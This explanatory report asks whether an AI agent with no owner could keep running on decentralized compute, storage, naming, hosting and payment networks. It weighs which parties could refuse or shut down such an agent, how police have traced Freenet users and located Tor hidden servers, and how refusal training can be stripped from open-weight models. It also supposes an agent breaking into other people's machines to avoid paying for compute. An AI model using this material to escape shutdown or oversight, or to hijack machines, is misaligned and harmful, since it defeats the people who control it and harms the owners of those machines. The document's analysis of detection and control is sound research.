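# Decentralized compute, storage and naming networks as hosts for AI agents without owners

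## What an AI agent needs from a host, and who could refuse it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task over many steps. The program sends the model a description of the current situation, and the model returns text. The program turns that text into an action, such as running code, opening a web page or making a payment, then sends the result back to the model to get the next step. Almost every agent has a person or company that started it, pays its bills and is responsible for what it does. An ownerless agent would keep running without anyone in that position.

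An AI agent without an owner would still need somewhere to run. Over the past quarter century, volunteers and companies have built networks that let anyone rent a computer, store a file, register a name or run a hidden server without opening an account. Most are peer-to-peer networks, in which the participants' computers exchange data directly and share the work that a company's servers would otherwise do. Each computer is a node, its owner is a node operator, and a node operator who rents out computing power or storage is a provider. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for an agent that earns enough to sustain its own operation, and describes such an agent as a near-term possibility. How soon one could exist depends a good deal on what it would need from other people and which of them could refuse.

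### What a running agent depends on

An agent's central component is its model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, which it can cut off at any time. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The developer and the websites that distribute an open-weight model can withdraw the download, but they can't recall copies that people already have.

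An agent needs processors to run its weights, and cloud companies ordinarily rent these out under contracts that give them broad discretion to refuse service. Under the customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, an account needs a valid email address and form of payment, and the customer must declare that they can lawfully enter into contracts. The company may suspend service immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the use is a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose it to liability. It may also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with a government request. The agreement makes the account holder responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorized or not, so an agent running there has a nominal owner even if nobody is watching it. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that pay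 their own way, starts from the problem that an agent cannot run without computing power and energy, and centralized clouds expect a human's payment method.

An agent needs a disk to store its memory. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes the usual arrangement, in which the program holds the current session in fast working memory and moves it to databases when the session closes. The same cloud company often supplies both the processors and the disk, so the agent loses both if that company refuses service. It can replace the processors by renting others, but if it loses the only copy of its records, or of the secret key to its funds, the loss is permanent.

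The agent also needs a network connection, which can be refused by the host's internet provider or by another provider further along the route. Protect the Stack, a statement signed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and more than fifty other groups, argues that companies at this level of the internet should stay out of policing content. It also records how often they have been drawn into doing so. Nigeria, for example, ordered internet providers to block Twitter for months. The statement stresses that such refusals are blunt, since a cloud host can typically deny service only to a whole site or account. That objection is serious when the target is one unlawful post, but has less force when somebody wants to stop a program entirely.

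An agent that only makes outgoing requests can do without a public address, but one that sells a service needs a way for customers to find it. Normally that means buying a domain name from a company called a registrar. The wider naming system translates the name into the address of a server. Registrars work under contract to ICANN, the body that coordinates the system. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's committee of governments (the GAC), says that since 5 April 2024 those contracts have obliged registrars, and the registries above them, to mitigate or disrupt abuse of domain names. Registrars must also verify a customer's contact details, currently within 15 days.

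A registrar can delay acting on abuse, but it answers to ICANN. Domain Incite, a trade news site, reported that Trustname, an Estonian registrar that advertises itself as "bulletproof", confirmed that one of its domains was abusive and took three days to suspend it. ICANN held that this was not prompt, sent its third notice of breach in five weeks and threatened to withdraw the company's accreditation.

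Then there is money. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to fund itself as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over a day or a week, and the right side is its costs over the same period: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million word fragments of model output a day, at a cost of around $75. They add that an agent might avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines.

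Banks, card networks and payment processors can all refuse a customer, and they have pressured firms far richer than any agent into changing what they do. In July 2025 Valve removed a number of adult games from its store, Steam. Valve said that losing its payment methods would have prevented customers from buying anything else (404 Media, *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*). It later said that the processors had rejected its policy of trying to carry any game that was legal to distribute, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand (GamingOnLinux, *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content*, 2025).

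Each of these suppliers is a potential chokepoint, a party or component whose refusal would stop a service even if everything else kept working. When several companies dropped the social network Parler in 2021, EFF noted that private firms have strong rights under US law to refuse to host or support speech they dislike. EFF worried about many firms refusing together, but a single refusal might be enough to stop an agent with one host and one source of funds.

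### Renting a machine, or calling a company's model

Agents fall into two broad designs, and the list of people who can stop them differs between the two.

In the more common design, the agent's program runs on a modest computer, perhaps a laptop, and sends each request to a model on a company's servers. The company sees every step of reasoning that passes through and can cut the agent off by closing the account. Bollinger and colleagues call this the inference chokepoint (inference means running a trained model). A few cloud providers run most of the strongest models, so an agent that relies on one of those models has to send its reasoning through them. A cybersecurity director interviewed for the study rated monitoring traffic to those providers as the most reliable detection method available. Bollinger and colleagues caution that so much legitimate software now calls the same servers that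 traffic volume alone reveals little.

The alternative is to run an open-weight model directly, so that no model company sees the requests or can switch the model off. The model's built-in refusals offer little protection, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove them. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

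Bollinger and colleagues say that when an agent runs entirely on its operator's own hardware, no third party can see what it is doing. An ownerless agent would have no hardware of its own, so it would have to rent from a provider, which would be a third party.

Some services sit between the two designs by running open-weight models and selling the output for cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive the people who deployed them, gives Venice.ai as an example that requires no account. The agent is still calling somebody else's server, and the seller could refuse it. But other sellers can offer the same weights, so an agent refused by one could use the same model through another.

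### Blockchains, token payments and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and keep in agreement without a central bookkeeper. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes such ledgers as tamper-evident and tamper-resistant. The computers, called nodes, gather new transactions into blocks, and each block contains a short fingerprint, or hash, of the block before it. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so anyone with a copy can detect the change. The best-known public blockchains require node operators to commit resources for a chance to add the next block. Operators commit computing power under "proof of work" and funds that can be confiscated under the rules in "proof of stake". Anyone may take part on those terms, which makes it hard for any single operator to keep a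 transaction out.

A token is a unit of value that exists as an entry on such a ledger, and a token payment is a signed instruction to move it. The payer's wallet, a piece of software that holds a secret number called a private key, signs the instruction with that key. The nodes check the signature and the balance, and the next block records the transfer, usually for a fee. No bank has to approve it. Control of the funds depends on holding the key, not on a verified identity, as Qu and colleagues point out, so a program can hold money as easily as a person can. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a wallet lets an agent make payments without a human approving each one, but that an administrator can still shut down the server the agent runs on. The survey therefore rejects the claim by promoters of "agentic wallets" that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Some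 token issuers can also block payments. For example, the company behind a stablecoin, a token that tracks the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze the coins in a given wallet.

A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and runs when a transaction triggers it. It can hold tokens and pay them out by fixed rules. In a market for computing power, it can take a renter's deposit and release it to the provider gradually over the rental. Unless its developers built in a way to change it, nobody can alter it afterwards. Overriding The DAO, a smart contract that went wrong in 2016, took a disputed change to the rules of the whole Ethereum network (Hu and Fangting, 2026, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*). Because every node repeats a smart contract's calculations, running a large language model in one is prohibitively expensive. An "on-chain" agent therefore keeps its money,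 and perhaps some of its rules, on the blockchain, and runs its model on an ordinary computer somewhere else.

### What the host cannot do

Claims that nobody can shut down a program on these networks tend to run together several properties that need separating.

A network is *permissionless* if anyone who follows the protocol may join or use it without an account or approval, and *decentralized* if many independent parties run it and none of them controls the whole. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example of a network that is permissionless but not decentralized: anyone may start a node, but every node runs on Google's cloud in the United States, so Google could take the whole network down. The example is plausible, since NIST observes that blockchain systems in general still depend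 on web servers and commercial clouds.

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and a permissionless one has no step at which somebody reviews a customer. But each machine belongs to an operator who can delete a file, decline a job or shut the machine down. The effect of one operator's refusal depends on what the machine was doing. If a thousand nodes hold copies of a file, the file survives even if 999 of them delete it. A running program may exist on only one machine, and then that machine's operator can evict it, which means ending the workload against the wishes of the person or agent paying for it. Qu and colleagues accept that shutting down the machine disables any agent tied to a single host, however much money the agent has.

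A host may be able to stop a workload that it cannot see inside. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. The operator can still stop a workload in a TEE because, as the Ritual engineer's essay explains, the operator controls the network connection and the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among its tenants. Hu and Fangting write that none of the parties involved can see inside or stop agents in TEEs, but an operator does not need to see inside an agent to stop it. Secrecy does make it harder to evict a single workload, because an operator who cannot tell which of a hundred sealed workloads is causing trouble may have to end all of them or none.

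Hu and Fangting also write that an agent on a blockchain "can only go bankrupt", and that anyone could revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. That may be true of what the ledger records, but topping up the wallet would not restore a memory that a provider had wiped from a disk in the meantime. In the same paper, which is partly design fiction, they expect control to move to the edges, where stablecoin issuers freeze funds and websites drop their links to the agent.

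*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* defines permissionless compute as computation that anyone, even a smart contract, can buy without the consent of a company or jurisdiction. Comparable services exist for the other layers an agent needs, but all of these services still run over ordinary internet providers' networks.

| Layer | Who can ordinarily refuse | Kind of network that offers it without an account |
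|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud company | Markets where providers rent out processors for tokens, such as Akash |
| Storage | Cloud company | Peer-to-peer file networks such as IPFS; storage networks that charge in tokens, such as Filecoin and Arweave |
| Naming | Registrar, registry | Name systems on a blockchain, such as the Ethereum Name Service |
| Reach | Internet provider, web host | Networks that relay traffic through volunteers' machines to hide where a server is, such as Tor and I2P |
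| Money | Bank, card network, payment processor | Permissionless blockchains that carry tokens, such as Bitcoin and Ethereum |

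## Freenet, I2P and ZeroNet, and how police worked against them, 2000 to 2026

Freenet was released in 2000 as a way to publish files anonymously on disk space that volunteers donate. In early 2023 the nonprofit behind Freenet gave the name to a newer system, until then called Locutus, and the original became Hyphanet. Courts and researchers mostly still call the original network Freenet. I2P, the Invisible Internet Project, dates from 2003 and hides where a server is. ZeroNet dates from 2015 and relies on a website's visitors to distribute it.

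All three are permissionless. Police have nevertheless found and prosecuted many Freenet users, mostly without touching the files those users were looking for.

### How Freenet stores a file

To publish a file, a user gives it to the Freenet program on their own computer. The program cuts the file into blocks, encrypts each one and sends them to other nodes. The program also adds spare blocks, according to *Blackice project*, a paper about the network. It then produces an index of the blocks, called a manifest, and a string of characters called a manifest key. Anyone with the key can find the blocks and rebuild the file. Freenet has no search function, so people share keys by email or on message boards.

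Freenet chooses which disks store a block by comparing numbers. Roos, Schiller and colleagues explain in *Measuring Freenet in the Wild* that each node has a location, a number in the same range as the hashes that identify blocks. A node forwards a new block to the neighbor whose location is closest to the block's hash, and that neighbor does the same. A node on the path keeps a copy if it is closer to the hash than all its own neighbors. The last node on the path also keeps a copy, as does any node that was online for at least 20 of the previous 48 hours.

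Operators therefore hold material that they did not choose and can't read. In *United States v. Eric Robert Johnson*, an appeal over a Freenet search, Judge Thompson (2026) wrote that users can at most see that an encrypted block is in their cache. Whether storing or relaying a block could make them liable is a separate legal question.

Downloading works similarly. The reader's node requests the blocks from its direct neighbors, called peers. A peer that has a block sends it back, and one that doesn't have it forwards the request to one of its own peers. Each request carries a counter, "hops to live", which starts at 18 and limits how far the request can travel.

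If the counter always fell by one, a peer that received an 18 would know that the sender had started the request. Freenet's developers therefore made the first few steps random. Hyphanet's *Police departments tracking efforts based on false statistics* explains that a connection has a 50% chance of passing on an 18 unchanged.

Users also choose whether the program connects to strangers (Opennet mode) or only to people they have picked (Darknet mode). In Opennet mode, those strangers can see the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

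### Files and pages, but no processors

I2P passes traffic through several volunteers' machines under layers of encryption, so that neither end learns where the other is. It stores nothing, so a website on I2P runs on an ordinary server that somebody owns or rents, and it goes offline when that server does.

On ZeroNet, a publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key gives the site its address, and the publisher signs each version with the private key. A visitor's program downloads the site from earlier visitors, checks the signature and serves the site to later visitors. A visitor can delete their copy but can't alter it without making the signature invalid. If the publisher loses the private key, nobody can update the site again.

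None of these networks provides a processor for an agent to run on. Navigating the Darkweb's *Hyphanet (formerly Freenet)* describes the original Freenet as suitable only for static content. Its forums imitate live updates by publishing new files under new keys, which can be slow. An agent could store model weights there, but would have to download them to a computer elsewhere to use them. At 1,000 kibibytes a second, near the upper end of ordinary Freenet speeds, a 20-gigabyte model would take more than five hours to download, even if the node did nothing else. I2P could carry messages to and from a running agent, but the agent would still need to rent a machine.

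Slashdot's *Freenet 2023* carried an announcement in which Ian Clarke, who designed the original Freenet, compared the old network to a decentralized hard drive and the new one to a decentralized computer. The new network is now running, and its first application is a group chat called River, according to Slashdot's *New Freenet Network Launches, Along With 'River' Group Chat* (2026). Small programs determine what data the network may hold under a given key and how that data may change, which is enough for a chat room or a shared database but far from enough to run a large language model.

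### Identifying the people who asked

Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and colleagues examined 70,000 manifests from forums devoted to child sexual abuse material. In *Statistical Detection of Downloaders in Freenet* (2017), they found that about 35% of all Freenet traffic was for those manifests.

Police joined Freenet because they could not get a host to delete the files, whose blocks were spread over the disks of people who could not tell what they were holding. Investigators collected keys from message boards, from sites inside Freenet and from earlier cases, and built a library of the blocks those keys led to. They then ran nodes that looked ordinary but used a modified program, Freenet Roundup, to log requests from strangers.

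The program discards requests with fewer than 16 hops remaining, since those probably came from further away. A server compares the rest with the library. When a block matches, a formula estimates whether the sender wanted the file or was relaying someone else's request. Police can then ask the internet provider whose address it was. If the request had come from an agent on a rented machine, that inquiry would lead to the company that rents out the machine.

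The hop counter alone is poor evidence. An earlier method, which Missouri police described in public documents, treated a node as the source if all its requests for a file arrived with a count of 18. Hyphanet's developers objected that a node with ten connections has, on average, five neighbors whose 18s it passes on unchanged. That leaves six possible sources, so the police would be wrong about 83% of the time. Collecting more requests would not help, because the program randomly decides once per connection whether to pass on 18s unchanged.

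Levine's group counted requests instead. In *United States v. Alden Dickerman*, Judge Kelly (2020) repeated a simple example that an investigator had given in court. In the example, a file has 1,000 blocks and every node has ten peers. The downloader sends about 100 requests to each peer, including any police node among them. Each of the other peers divides its 100 requests among ten more nodes, so a police node connected to one of those peers receives about ten.

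The 2017 paper put this into a formula, which the Freenet developer Babenhauserheide (2020), in *Errors in the Levine 2017 paper on attacks against Freenet*, reproduces:

P(downloader | r) = B(r; T, 1/g) / [B(r; T, 1/g) + g × B(r; T, 1/(gh))]

This is a slightly simplified but equivalent form. Here r is the number of requests that reached the police node, T is the total number the downloader sent, g is the number of peers the suspect has, and h is the number of peers a downloader one step further away would have. B(r; T, p) is the binomial probability of receiving exactly r requests out of T when each has probability p of arriving. The denominator has an extra g because any of the suspect's g peers could be the real downloader.

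With 1,000 requests and ten peers each, the probability that the suspect is the downloader is 15% at 40 requests, 67% at 41, and over 99.99% at 45.

Levine and colleagues reported a false positive rate of about 2% when they applied the 2017 method to real Freenet traffic. Their later paper, *A Forensically Sound Method of Identifying Downloaders and Uploaders in Freenet* (2020), reported rates of 0.2% (±0.3 percentage points) for downloaders and 0.9% (±1.8 points) for uploaders. The test detected only 44% of uploaders.

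These rates are the share of relayers that the test wrongly flags. The share of suspects who are innocent can be much higher. Suppose a police node logs 900 relayed downloads and 100 original ones, and flags all 100 originals. A 2% error rate adds 18 relayers, who make up 15% of everyone flagged. A 0.2% rate would add about two.

### The argument over equal shares

Freenet's developers say the 2017 formula wrongly assumes that a node divides its requests evenly among its peers. Babenhauserheide quotes the source code, which compares the locations of each peer's own peers and picks the route that gets closest to the block. A well-connected peer offers more routes, so it receives more than an equal share of the requests.

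Some indirect evidence supports this. Slow Freenet nodes may have five peers and fast ones 55. Babenhauserheide calculates that equal sharing would send a slow node more than twice the traffic it could handle. Yet slow nodes work normally.

Babenhauserheide then tried a rough correction, doubling the share that a police node with twice the usual number of peers would receive. In one scenario, this reduced the probability that the suspect was the downloader from almost 100% to less than one in a billion. Babenhauserheide calls this a quick check that no statistician has reviewed.

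In the ten-peer example, the same correction raises the dividing line from 41 requests to 82, so a count of 50 would point strongly to a relayer instead of a downloader. But 50 fits neither explanation well under either version of the formula. The original predicts about 100 requests from a downloader and 10 from a relayer, while the corrected one predicts 200 and 20. Because the formula compares only those two explanations, it can give near certainty to one that fits badly if the other fits worse. Neither version's 99.99% is therefore a reliable probability, and the error rates measured on the live network are better evidence.

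The developers dispute those too, arguing in Hyphanet's *The discredited Levine 2017 approach is still used* that the 2017 check could detect a mistake only when requests for the same file arrived with different hop counts. Freenet usually sends requests along the same route, so a relayer's requests would tend to arrive with the same count and the mistake would go unnoticed.

Babenhauserheide says the 2020 tests twice flagged the researchers' own nodes, which had downloaded nothing. Two such errors don't rule out an error rate as low as 0.2%. Babenhauserheide adds that investigators wait for three flagged downloads before reporting anyone. That is a strong safeguard if the errors are independent, but a relayer connected to a heavy downloader for weeks could be flagged repeatedly for the same reason.

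### What the courts decided

US courts have let police use the method, though they decided the main appeals on other grounds. In April 2015, Alden Dickerman's computer requested 69 blocks of one file from police nodes within about two minutes. In applying for a search warrant, the officer wrote that the number and timing of the requests indicated that Dickerman's computer was the original requester, but did not explain why. The state judge who signed the warrant later testified that some of the technical details were "Greek" to him.

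The Eighth Circuit upheld the search in 2020 because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. It did not decide whether the application had shown probable cause, the standard for a warrant. Kelly wrote that the officer would have done better to describe the algorithm and its error rate. The opinion also noted that every similar Freenet investigation by the same investigator had turned up child abuse material. That suggests few innocent people were searched in those investigations, although the court did not give the number of investigations.

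In June 2026 the First Circuit went further and found probable cause in Robert Daigle's case. Somebody at Daigle's address had requested three known files within ten minutes. Nine months later the FBI searched the house and found abuse material. In its opinion, which FindLaw reprints as *United States of America v. Robert Daigle*, the court stressed how many steps a user must take to obtain a key and request a file. The court took its description of Freenet from the FBI's application, including the statement that the program divides requests in "roughly equal amounts". Daigle did not contest the formula on appeal.

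A month later the same court considered Eric Johnson's argument that logging Freenet requests was itself a search and needed a warrant. Thompson held that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy after choosing Opennet, where the program warns that an attacker "with moderate resources" may be able to trace a user. Levine had testified that the false positive rate was no more than 2.3%. The court left open whether Darknet users have a stronger claim to privacy. They are also harder to observe, since police would have to get one of them to accept a police node as a friend.

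### How content disappears without a censor

The prosecutions removed users and whatever was on their disks, but other copies of the files stayed on the network. A lack of requests removes a file more effectively. Each Freenet volunteer donates a fixed amount of disk space, and when it is full, new blocks replace old ones. Downloads create new copies along the way, so popular files survive while unrequested ones gradually disappear. Spare blocks delay this, but once too many blocks are gone, nobody can rebuild the file.

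Even in the early 2010s, when researchers paid the network more attention, Roos and colleagues found that retrieval had long delays and low success rates. An agent's backup would be especially vulnerable because an agent normally reads it only after something has gone wrong. To keep the backup available, the agent would have to keep requesting or republishing it.

ZeroNet content disappears faster because a site is available only while somebody who has a copy is online. A site with three visitors may go offline when all three switch off their computers. The publisher can keep a copy running, but then the site depends on that one machine.

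### The flood of February 2026

These networks are small. Researchers found 2,000 to 3,000 Freenet nodes online at once in 2009, and Roos and colleagues later counted close to 60,000 installations over eight weeks. Those figures are too old to show Hyphanet's present size. I2P's original founder, Lance James, told Krebs on Security (2026) that the network has between 15,000 and 20,000 devices on a given day. Wikipedia's figure was about 55,000.

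On 3 February 2026, I2P users began to report that tens of thousands of new nodes were overwhelming the network. The new nodes could not relay data, and they prevented users from reaching nodes that could. One user's router froze whenever it had more than 60,000 connections.

The source was Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one group's control) that had infected millions of TV boxes, digital picture frames and home routers. Its operators wrote on the chat service Discord that they had accidentally disrupted I2P while trying to add 700,000 of these devices to it. That number is at least 35 times I2P's normal size.

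Security companies had been taking down the servers that controlled Kimwolf, and its operators wanted a backup channel that was harder to take down. Krebs on Security reported that they were also experimenting with Tor, though Tor had no widespread disruption. About a week after the flood began, I2P was still running at around half its normal capacity, and its developers were distributing an update to make it more stable.

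This was a Sybil attack, in which one party joins a network under many identities. *A Botnet Accidentally Destroyed I2P (The Full Story)* describes earlier attacks of this kind on I2P in 2023 and 2024, which nobody has traced to a culprit. The network's modest size makes such attacks easier, according to I2P's own documentation as cited in *I2P 2.11.0 Ships Post-Quantum Crypto After Botnet Siege*.

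I2P had no central operator that could refuse 700,000 devices, and volunteers supplied all of its capacity. A large population of agents could unintentionally cause the same trouble if they all joined and used more capacity than they contributed. Kimwolf's operators lost their connection through their own mistake, and someone else's mistake could also disconnect an agent that relied on I2P.

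## Tor onion services and how hidden servers have been located, 2004 to 2026

Tor is a network of nearly 8,000 volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is communicating with whom. *Investigations in the so-called darknet* (Moßbrucker and Bongen, 2024), a report for the German broadcaster NDR, says about two million people use Tor every day. Since early 2004, Tor has also supported onion services, servers that visitors can reach only through Tor and whose location Tor hides. Like I2P, Tor hides a server but doesn't supply one, so the server still runs on a machine in a building and uses somebody's internet connection.

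An agent running as an onion service would have no registrar to suspend its name and no public IP address for a complainant to look up. Anyone who wanted to stop it would first have to find the machine hosting it. Police have found such machines many times, and court records show much of how they did it.

### How a visitor and a hidden server meet

When someone uses Tor to visit an ordinary website, the program on their computer picks a path through three relays, called a circuit, and wraps the data in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, revealing where to send the rest. The first relay sees the user's address and the last sees the destination, but no relay sees both.

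When someone connects to an onion service, the visitor and the server each build a circuit through Tor, and the two circuits meet at a relay. According to the Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, the server first builds circuits to three relays, which serve as introduction points and accept messages on its behalf. It then signs a descriptor, a short file listing those introduction points, and uploads it through Tor to a directory spread across many relays.

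A visitor who knows the service's address fetches the descriptor and checks its signature. The visitor's program chooses another relay as a rendezvous point and leaves a one-time secret there. It sends the secret and the rendezvous point's location to an introduction point, which forwards them to the server. The server builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point and presents the secret to the relay there, which then joins the two circuits. The data crosses six relays, three chosen by each side.

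An onion service's address, like a ZeroNet site's, comes from a public key, so no registrar issues it or can revoke it. The address is a long string ending in ".onion". Whoever holds the matching private key can move the service to another machine and keep the address, and a thief who copies the key can take the address over. The Tor Project's *Protocol overview* explains that the current version lets an operator keep the main key offline and give the server only subordinate signing keys. An ownerless agent would have no offline place for the main key, so the key would be on a rented machine, where the provider could copy it unless the hardware prevented that.

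Tor is partly centralized. A few trusted servers, called directory authorities, vote every hour on the list of relays that make up the network, and their operators can exclude relays they consider hostile. The authorities do not approve or reject onion services.

### Attacks on the network

The relay next to the server sees the server's real address. In Tor's early design, a server chose that relay afresh for each new circuit. In *Locating Hidden Servers* (2006), Øverlier and Syverson showed that a single hostile relay could exploit this. They set up two hidden servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, and connected to them repeatedly, which made the servers build a new circuit each time. The hostile relay compared the traffic passing through it with the visitor's traffic to detect when the server had chosen it. Finding a server took between a few minutes and a few hours.

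Tor had about 250 relays at the time of the experiments. If a server chose evenly among them, a thousand connections would give a hostile relay a 98% chance of being next to the server at least once:

1 − (249/250)^1000 ≈ 0.98

The researchers' relay also exaggerated its uptime and bandwidth, so servers picked it more often than that.

In January 2006 the Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* confirmed the attack and introduced guard relays. A server now picks a handful of relays for the position next to it and keeps using them. If it picks three guards from 250 equally likely relays, a particular hostile relay has a 1.2% chance of being among them. That chance grows only as the server replaces its guards, no matter how many connections it makes.

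*Trawling for Tor Hidden Services* (Biryukov, Pustogarov and Weinmann, 2013) described an attack through Tor's directory. Six relays held a service's descriptors each day, and anyone could work out in advance which six. An attacker could therefore arrange to run all of them, count the requests for the service and refuse to answer. Refusing made the service unreachable without revealing its location, and was the closest Tor has come to a registrar's power to suspend a domain.

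The researchers also described a way to find the addresses of a significant fraction of all onion services over a year. They tried to identify only their own server. One of the services they studied controlled a botnet, which they called the first publicly documented botnet to use onion services this way. Its operator had apparently boasted about it on Reddit in April 2012.

A real attack through the directory followed within a year. Tor's co-founder Roger Dingledine, writing as arma (2014), described it that July in *Tor security advisory*. About 115 relays had joined the network on 30 January and stayed until Tor removed them on 4 July, by which time they supplied about 6.4% of the network's guard capacity. When one of them received a request to publish or fetch a service's descriptor, it encoded the service's name in a signal sent back along the circuit. If another hostile relay was the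 guard on that circuit, it read the signal and matched the name to an IP address. Tor's monitoring had detected the relays when they joined, but the developers decided the group was too small to worry about.

Court papers later connected the attack to Carnegie Mellon University. Papers from the prosecution of Brian Farrell, who helped run the drug market Silk Road 2.0, state that the university's Software Engineering Institute identified his IP address in July 2014 while doing research on Tor. That November, police in Europe and the United States shut down Silk Road 2.0 and many other sites in Operation Onymous. *Onion Services in the Wild* (Tippe and Tippe, 2024) cites a press release reporting the seizure of more than 400 onion services. The public record does not show how many of those the university's relays located.

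Tor's update stopped relays from sending that signal, but arma warned that someone who can watch both ends of a circuit can still match the traffic by its timing and volume.

### Mistakes on the server

Attacks like these are rare in court records. Tippe and Tippe studied 136 US criminal cases involving Tor, found through Justice Department press releases. Three involved an attack on Tor's protocol, and all three went back to the 2014 relays. Sixteen of the 136 cases concerned people who ran onion services. In six of those, a misconfigured server provided the lead that identified the operator. In three, the lead came from metadata, such as IP addresses left in logs, and in one it came from the 2014 attack. *A Study of Deanonymization Attacks of Onion Services* (2024), which looked at 22 criminal cases, also found that investigators' methods differed from the attacks academics study.

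The sample favors successful investigations, because prosecutors announce charges and convictions, not servers they failed to find. Tippe and Tippe also had to drop 48 cases because the files contained too little information. Police may leave some of their better methods out of such files.

Playpen, a site for sharing child abuse material, is the clearest example of a misconfigured onion service. A foreign police agency told the FBI about a suspect IP address, and the FBI found that the site answered there directly, without Tor. How the agency found the address is not public. FBI agents obtained a warrant and copied the server. In its logs they found that the administrator had once logged in from a traceable address, and through the hosting account they found payment records and more addresses. The FBI then took over the site and used it to deliver malware that sent it visitors' real IP addresses.

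Freedom Hosting hosted other people's onion sites, so finding it exposed all of them. In 2013 investigators obtained an IP address for it, but their method does not appear in the court documents that Tippe and Tippe quote. Payment details for the hosting account led to a postal address in Dublin, and Irish police confirmed that the operator, Eric Marques, lived there. Police cracked the server's encryption password, took over the infrastructure and planted malware on the hosted sites. The targets included accounts at an onion email service as well as the abuse sites.

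The FBI's account of how it found the server for Silk Road, the first large drug market on Tor, is still in dispute. An agent told the court that the site's login page had leaked the address of a server in Iceland. Outside security specialists said the technical evidence did not fit that explanation, and the defense argued that the government's log files contained implausible information. Because the defendant, Ross Ulbricht, had not admitted running the site, he had not claimed a privacy interest in its server, and so the judge never resolved the question.

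Much of the remaining evidence came from people and payments. In all 16 operator cases, investigators worked undercover and searched accounts linked to the suspects, including hosting accounts, and in 11 they traced cryptocurrency. In 2017, investigators caught one administrator through the cryptocurrency used to pay for a server. Police most often identified drug sellers by watching them in person or questioning accomplices. An ownerless agent would not mail parcels or have accomplices to question, but it would have a hosting account and a payment history.

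### Boystown and the internet provider

Boystown, another site for child abuse material, had 400,000 members, according to DW's *German police bust darknet child sex abuse platform*. Moßbrucker and Bongen reported in September 2024 that German police had tracked down one of its administrators, Andreas G., through timing analysis. They called the investigation the first documented use of the technique in the Tor network worldwide.

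Tor relays forward each burst of data almost immediately and at about the same size, so someone watching both sides of a relay can match incoming and outgoing bursts without decrypting anything. Andreas G. used Ricochet, a chat program that turns each user's computer into an onion service, so police could send him a message and know exactly when to look for it. heise online's *Boystown investigations* explains that police would have had to watch several hundred relays, presumably including some they had set up themselves, until one of them was next to the guard.

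From that, the police knew which guard Andreas G. was using but not who was connecting to it. A Frankfurt court ordered the internet provider Telefónica to report which of its O2 customers connected to that relay. *Law enforcement undermines Tor*, a post on marx.wtf by Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club (a German hackers' association), reports that the order allowed up to three months of surveillance but Telefónica completed it within days. Marx, who reviewed some of the case documents, argues that German law provides no basis for searching all of a provider's customers in this way. heise online could not establish how the police knew that the suspect used O2. In December 2022 a court sentenced Andreas G. to a long prison term.

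The Tor Project and the people who saw the documents disagree about how broadly the technique applies. In *Is Tor still safe to use?*, isabela and pavel (2024) wrote for the Tor Project that the suspect used an outdated version of Ricochet without newer protections. Marx counts four identifications in the investigation, two of them involving ordinary onion services with current-style addresses. The Tor Project later added that those services probably lacked the protections too. It had not seen the documents, and prosecutors would neither confirm nor deny that they had used timing analysis.

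The case shows that police could get useful help from an ordinary internet provider that was not running a relay or hosting the site. But the surveillance took place between 2019 and 2021, before those protections became standard, so the same approach may not work on an up-to-date server.

Quiet services are easier to trace. Moßbrucker, in *Dark web* (Linow and Muno, 2024), gives the example of a newspaper's online drop box, which receives little traffic until a source sends a file. An agent with only a few customers would have the same problem. Regular outages can also help locate a service. heise online reports that investigators of the forum Deutschland im Deep Web in 2017 are said to have noticed that the site went offline every day. The outages matched the routine disconnections of the operator's home internet line.

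Police may have used timing analysis more widely. US defense lawyers have cited government emails from 2018 and 2019 that mention "guard research" and a project called "good listener". Online posts connect the emails to an alleged joint operation called Liberty Lane, which the Tor Project regards as speculation.

### What Tor changed, and an attack published in 2026

Tor's current onion addresses use version 3 of the protocol. The Tor Project's *Hidden services* says this version uses stronger cryptography and reveals less to the relays that hold descriptors. It also adds random values to the calculation that assigns descriptors to relays, which makes it much harder for an attacker to plan ahead to control a particular service's descriptors. Version 3 addresses the weaknesses of 2013, but it doesn't disguise the timing of traffic or correct a misconfigured server.

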